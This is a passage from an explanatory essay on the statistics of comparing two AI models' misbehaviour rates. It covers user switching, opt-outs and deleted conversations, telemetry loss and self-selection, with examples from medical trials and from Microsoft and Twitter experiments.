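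Some users will switch models if the product lets them. Suppose model A misbehaves 35 times per 100,000 responses and model B 70 times, but 30% of the responses in the group assigned to B come from A because people switched back to it. That group's rate is then 59.5 per 100,000, and the difference between the groups is 24.5 instead of 35. The smaller difference is the right one for predicting what happens if the developer makes B the default and lets people switch, but it understates how much worse B is for the people who keep using it.

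Intention-to-treat analysis tends to understate a treatment's effect. Murray and colleagues point out that this is a disadvantage in studies of harm, although researchers often consider it an advantage. Their example is the Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone therapy after the menopause. Women assigned to the therapy developed breast cancer at a 25% higher rate than women assigned to a placebo, but only 58% of the therapy group were still taking it after six years. For women who kept taking it, the estimated increase was 68%. The eight-year risk rose by 0.83 percentage points in the intention-to-treat analysis and by 1.44 in the analysis of continued use. Murray and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of estimate.

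A developer can do the same by dividing the difference of 24.5 by 70%, the share of responses that came from model B. The result, 35, is the difference in the responses B actually gave, provided that assignment affects misbehaviour only through which model responds.

The choice of unit also matters when comparing two models, because the developer randomises users, not responses. Suppose each group has a million users and both models misbehave 35 times per 100,000 responses, but people send model B 50% more messages. If model A's users receive 100 responses each, they encounter 35,000 incidents, while model B's users encounter 52,500. The rate per response measures how each model behaves in the conversations it gets. Randomising users supports a fair comparison of incidents per assigned user, but not necessarily of incidents per response, because a model can influence how much people use it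 and what they ask.

When a user gives up on model B after a week, they encounter no more of its misbehaviour, which makes B look better in a count per user. Medical researchers call an event that prevents the one being studied a competing event, such as a death from cancer in a study of strokes. Murray and colleagues advise reporting how often competing events occur in each group. For a chatbot, that would mean publishing how many users abandoned each model.

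### Opting out before and after assignment

If users choose whether to share their conversations before the developer assigns them a model, the consenting users assigned to each model are alike on average. Any difference beyond chance in how often they encounter misbehaviour is therefore due to the models. The result applies to consenting users but may not hold for those who opt out.

When users choose whether to opt out after being assigned a model, their choice can be a reaction to that model. Suppose the true rates are 35 for model A and 70 for model B, the new model, and users withdraw half of the conversations in which they catch model B misbehaving, but none of model A's. The developer then finds a rate of 35 for both models. Even if it kept every user in their assigned group, it could wrongly conclude that model B is no worse than model A.

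Switching off data sharing distorts the comparison less than deletion does. Suppose a fifth of users do long tasks, in which model A misbehaves 95 times per 100,000 responses and model B 190 times. The rates are 20 and 40 in everyone else's conversations, so the overall rates are again 35 and 70 if everyone uses the models equally. If half of the users doing long tasks with model B soon turn off data sharing, B's observed rate falls to about 57. That is about 1.6 times A's rate, although B actually misbehaves twice as often.

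A similar problem arises in medicine when patients join a trial after learning which treatment they would get. Papadogeorgou and colleagues analysed ARTEMIS, a trial in which randomly chosen hospitals offered heart attack patients vouchers for their share of a drug's cost. Hospitals without vouchers found it harder to enrol patients. The researchers divide patients into those who would join either way, only with the voucher, only without it, or never.

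Chatbot users can be divided in the same way. Some would keep sharing their conversations with either model, while others would stop only if given model B. The second kind are therefore missing only from the data for model B. Papadogeorgou and colleagues show that if the treatment influences joining in one direction only, weighting can recover its effect on people who would join either way. But recorded characteristics must again explain who joins, which is implausible if users opt out because they caught the model misbehaving.

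The developer could reduce the problem by grading responses as soon as the model gives them, while the developer still has the user's permission, and keeping only the count of incidents. If the user later deleted a conversation, any incident in it would stay in the count, though the developer's privacy terms would have to allow that. The developer could also compare only each user's first few conversations after being assigned a model, before many people have had a reason to change their settings, but this would miss misbehaviour that appears only after weeks of use.

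### Why randomisation cannot replace missing outcomes

The HIP analysis worked because the researchers knew whether the women who refused had died. Murray and colleagues use the term "pseudo-intention-to-treat" for an analysis that leaves out participants whose outcomes are missing.

Let R be 1 for users assigned to model B and 0 for those assigned to model A, and let Y be the number of incidents a user encounters. Let C be 1 if the developer cannot observe that user's outcome. Instead of comparing the averages of the two full groups, the developer can calculate only

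E[Y | R = 1, C = 0] − E[Y | R = 0, C = 0].

Wang and colleagues explain that randomisation would make this a fair substitute only if researchers also decided by chance who dropped out. Researchers control the random assignment (R), but not who drops out (C).

Trials can lose many participants, and more from one group than from the other. Murray and colleagues describe a trial of schizophrenia drugs in which 52% of patients assigned to newer drugs completed every visit, compared with 61% of those assigned to older ones.

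Murray and colleagues recommend including information collected after assignment in the weights, since a patient's worsening symptoms may predict dropout. For a chatbot user, the equivalent might be a run of complaints or thumbs-down ratings shortly before opting out. Without any assumption about the missing users, the possible ranges for the two models' misbehavior rates overlap almost completely, so the developer cannot tell which model is worse.

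### Lost telemetry in software experiments

Software companies have had the same problem when data failed to reach them. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments at Microsoft in which apps lost data because of bugs, weak connections or full storage. None of these losses came from users refusing permission, but missing data distorts a comparison in the same way whatever the cause.

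Skype tested a new design for the screen that asks users to rate a call. Ratings improved by 8% because a bug prevented the new version from submitting poor ratings. As a result, the two versions' rates of data loss differed by 13%. When the team fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, it found no significant difference. A chatbot would likewise look better if the conversations in which it misbehaved were missing from the data.

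The other case comes from OneNote, a note-taking app. The team compared three introductory screens with one for first-time users. It found about 4% more users in the one-screen group, and those users seemed less engaged. But a bug kept the three-screen version from reporting people who quit during the introduction, so the users it did report looked more engaged than the whole group was. After the team fixed the bug, a repeat of the experiment showed no improvement from using one screen.

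The unequal group sizes revealed the fault. If a developer assigns users to two groups with equal probability, the data should contain nearly equal numbers of users from each. With a million users in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.3%, so a 4% difference means something is removing users from one group. Analysts call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch.

This check can miss two kinds of loss. The first is equal loss in both groups. Gupchup and colleagues model the error as the sum of two parts. Applied to the two AI models, theirs gives

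true difference − measured difference = b × (loss in B − loss in A) + d × loss in B

Here b is how much higher model A's rate is in the lost data than in the recorded data, and d is how much larger the difference between the models is in the lost data. The group-size check can detect only the first part. In the example at the start of this section, both models lose 20% of their data, so the first part is zero. The difference between the models is 105 in the lost data and 35 in the recorded data, so d is 70. The second part is 20% of 70, or 14, which brings the true difference to 49.

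Microsoft had a similar problem when it tested a change to Skype's video decoder. Both groups lost more than 10% of their video data, and the remaining data showed no significant effect. The researchers then simulated the missing calls, assuming their quality resembled the worst tenth of calls and the change made them up to 5% better or worse. Under these assumptions, the change could have reduced the time video spent frozen by 2.5% or increased it by 2.4%. They classed the experiment as inconclusive, even though it had about 30 million observations in each group.

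The check can also miss unequal loss if the lost events are rare, as misbehaviour usually is. In the example where users withdraw half of model B's misbehaving conversations, only 35 conversations in every 100,000 disappear. In a group of 700,000, that is 245 conversations, far fewer than the difference in size that chance alone would typically produce between two such groups. The developer would need at least 63 million conversations in each group for a loss at this rate to produce a statistically significant gap. Even then, the gap might only mean that people talked to one model slightly less.

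A developer can do better by comparing the conversations it served with those it can analyse. Gupchup and colleagues use a similar method, matching each record from a user's app with a more reliable record of the same call on Skype's servers. An AI developer knows how many conversations each model had and can count how many users later withdrew. If users delete 2% of conversations for unrelated reasons, about 1.2 million conversations in each group would be enough to make the extra deletions under model B statistically significant. The developer would then learn that the comparison is unreliable, but not what was in the deleted conversations.

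Microsoft does not use a measure for decisions if more than 5% of the underlying data is missing. The researchers chose that threshold by simulating how often lost data would reverse decisions about Skype, so it does not apply directly to AI. It would probably be too high for rare misbehaviour, since losing 0.035% of conversations halved model B's measured rate.

Fixing the software does not always solve the problem either. In another Skype experiment, some video settings caused more data loss by exposing users to worse network conditions, and a 0.7% difference in loss invalidated the results. Repeating that experiment would have produced the same loss. For the same reason, repeating a comparison of two models will not help if people opt out because a model misbehaves.

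### Users who choose for themselves

A developer that does not want to assign models at random might let users choose a model, then compare those who picked model B with those who stayed on model A. Experiments at Twitter suggest that such a comparison can be badly wrong. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) studied four features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, a timeline ordered by an algorithm, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. For each feature, Twitter had randomly selected some users who would never get it. The others got it by default but could turn it off, and between 1% and 10% did.

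Twitter could still see these users' activity after they opted out of a feature, so the researchers could calculate each feature's intention-to-treat effect. They divided this effect by the share of users who kept the feature to get the effect on those users, using the same reasoning as in the HIP trial. They then ignored the group denied the feature and compared users who kept it with users who turned it off, as a company without a randomised experiment would have to do.

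The comparison of self-selected users gave the wrong direction of effect for three of the four features. It suggested that personalised notifications, emails and timelines reduced time spent on Twitter, but the randomised experiments showed that they increased it. For the filter, the direction was correct, but the comparison overstated the reduction in how often users blocked strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

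Weighting to adjust for 12 recorded characteristics, including the account's age, number of followers and privacy settings, made the two groups look similar on almost all of them, but the estimates were still wrong. Milli and colleagues suggest that people who change settings may be unusually heavy users. Or they may have turned off personalisation because, unlike most people, they use Twitter more without it. A developer comparing self-selected users of two models could face either problem. People who try a new model first may give it harder tasks, and people who return to the old one may do so because the new one worked badly for them.

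Horta Ribeiro, in *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"* (2022), argues that the poor results came from a flaw in the method. The more time people spend on Twitter, the more chances they have to turn a feature off, so those who opt out will tend to be heavy users whatever the feature does. Horta Ribeiro proposes splitting their activity into the periods before and after they opted out, and matching them with users who kept the feature and were similarly active in the earlier period. The post wrongly describes the original comparison as one between users who kept the feature and users denied it, but the objection applies to the actual comparison too.

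The proposal is sensible, but Horta Ribeiro did not test it on Twitter's data. Milli and colleagues left out recent activity because users who never opt out have no obvious date to measure it from. Matching on earlier activity might solve that problem, but it would not account for reasons for opting out that had not yet affected how much people used Twitter.

Milli and colleagues also see a broader "Catch-22" in which platforms give people choices because nobody can model their preferences well, yet a study of those choices usually has to account for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. Horta Ribeiro disputes this with a simulation in which the analysis recovers the correct effect even though a model predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance. This shows that researchers do not need to predict choices accurately. But the simulation has only one characteristic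 that affects both choice and outcome, and the analyst has a record of it. A developer comparing two AI models would rarely know that it had recorded every such characteristic.
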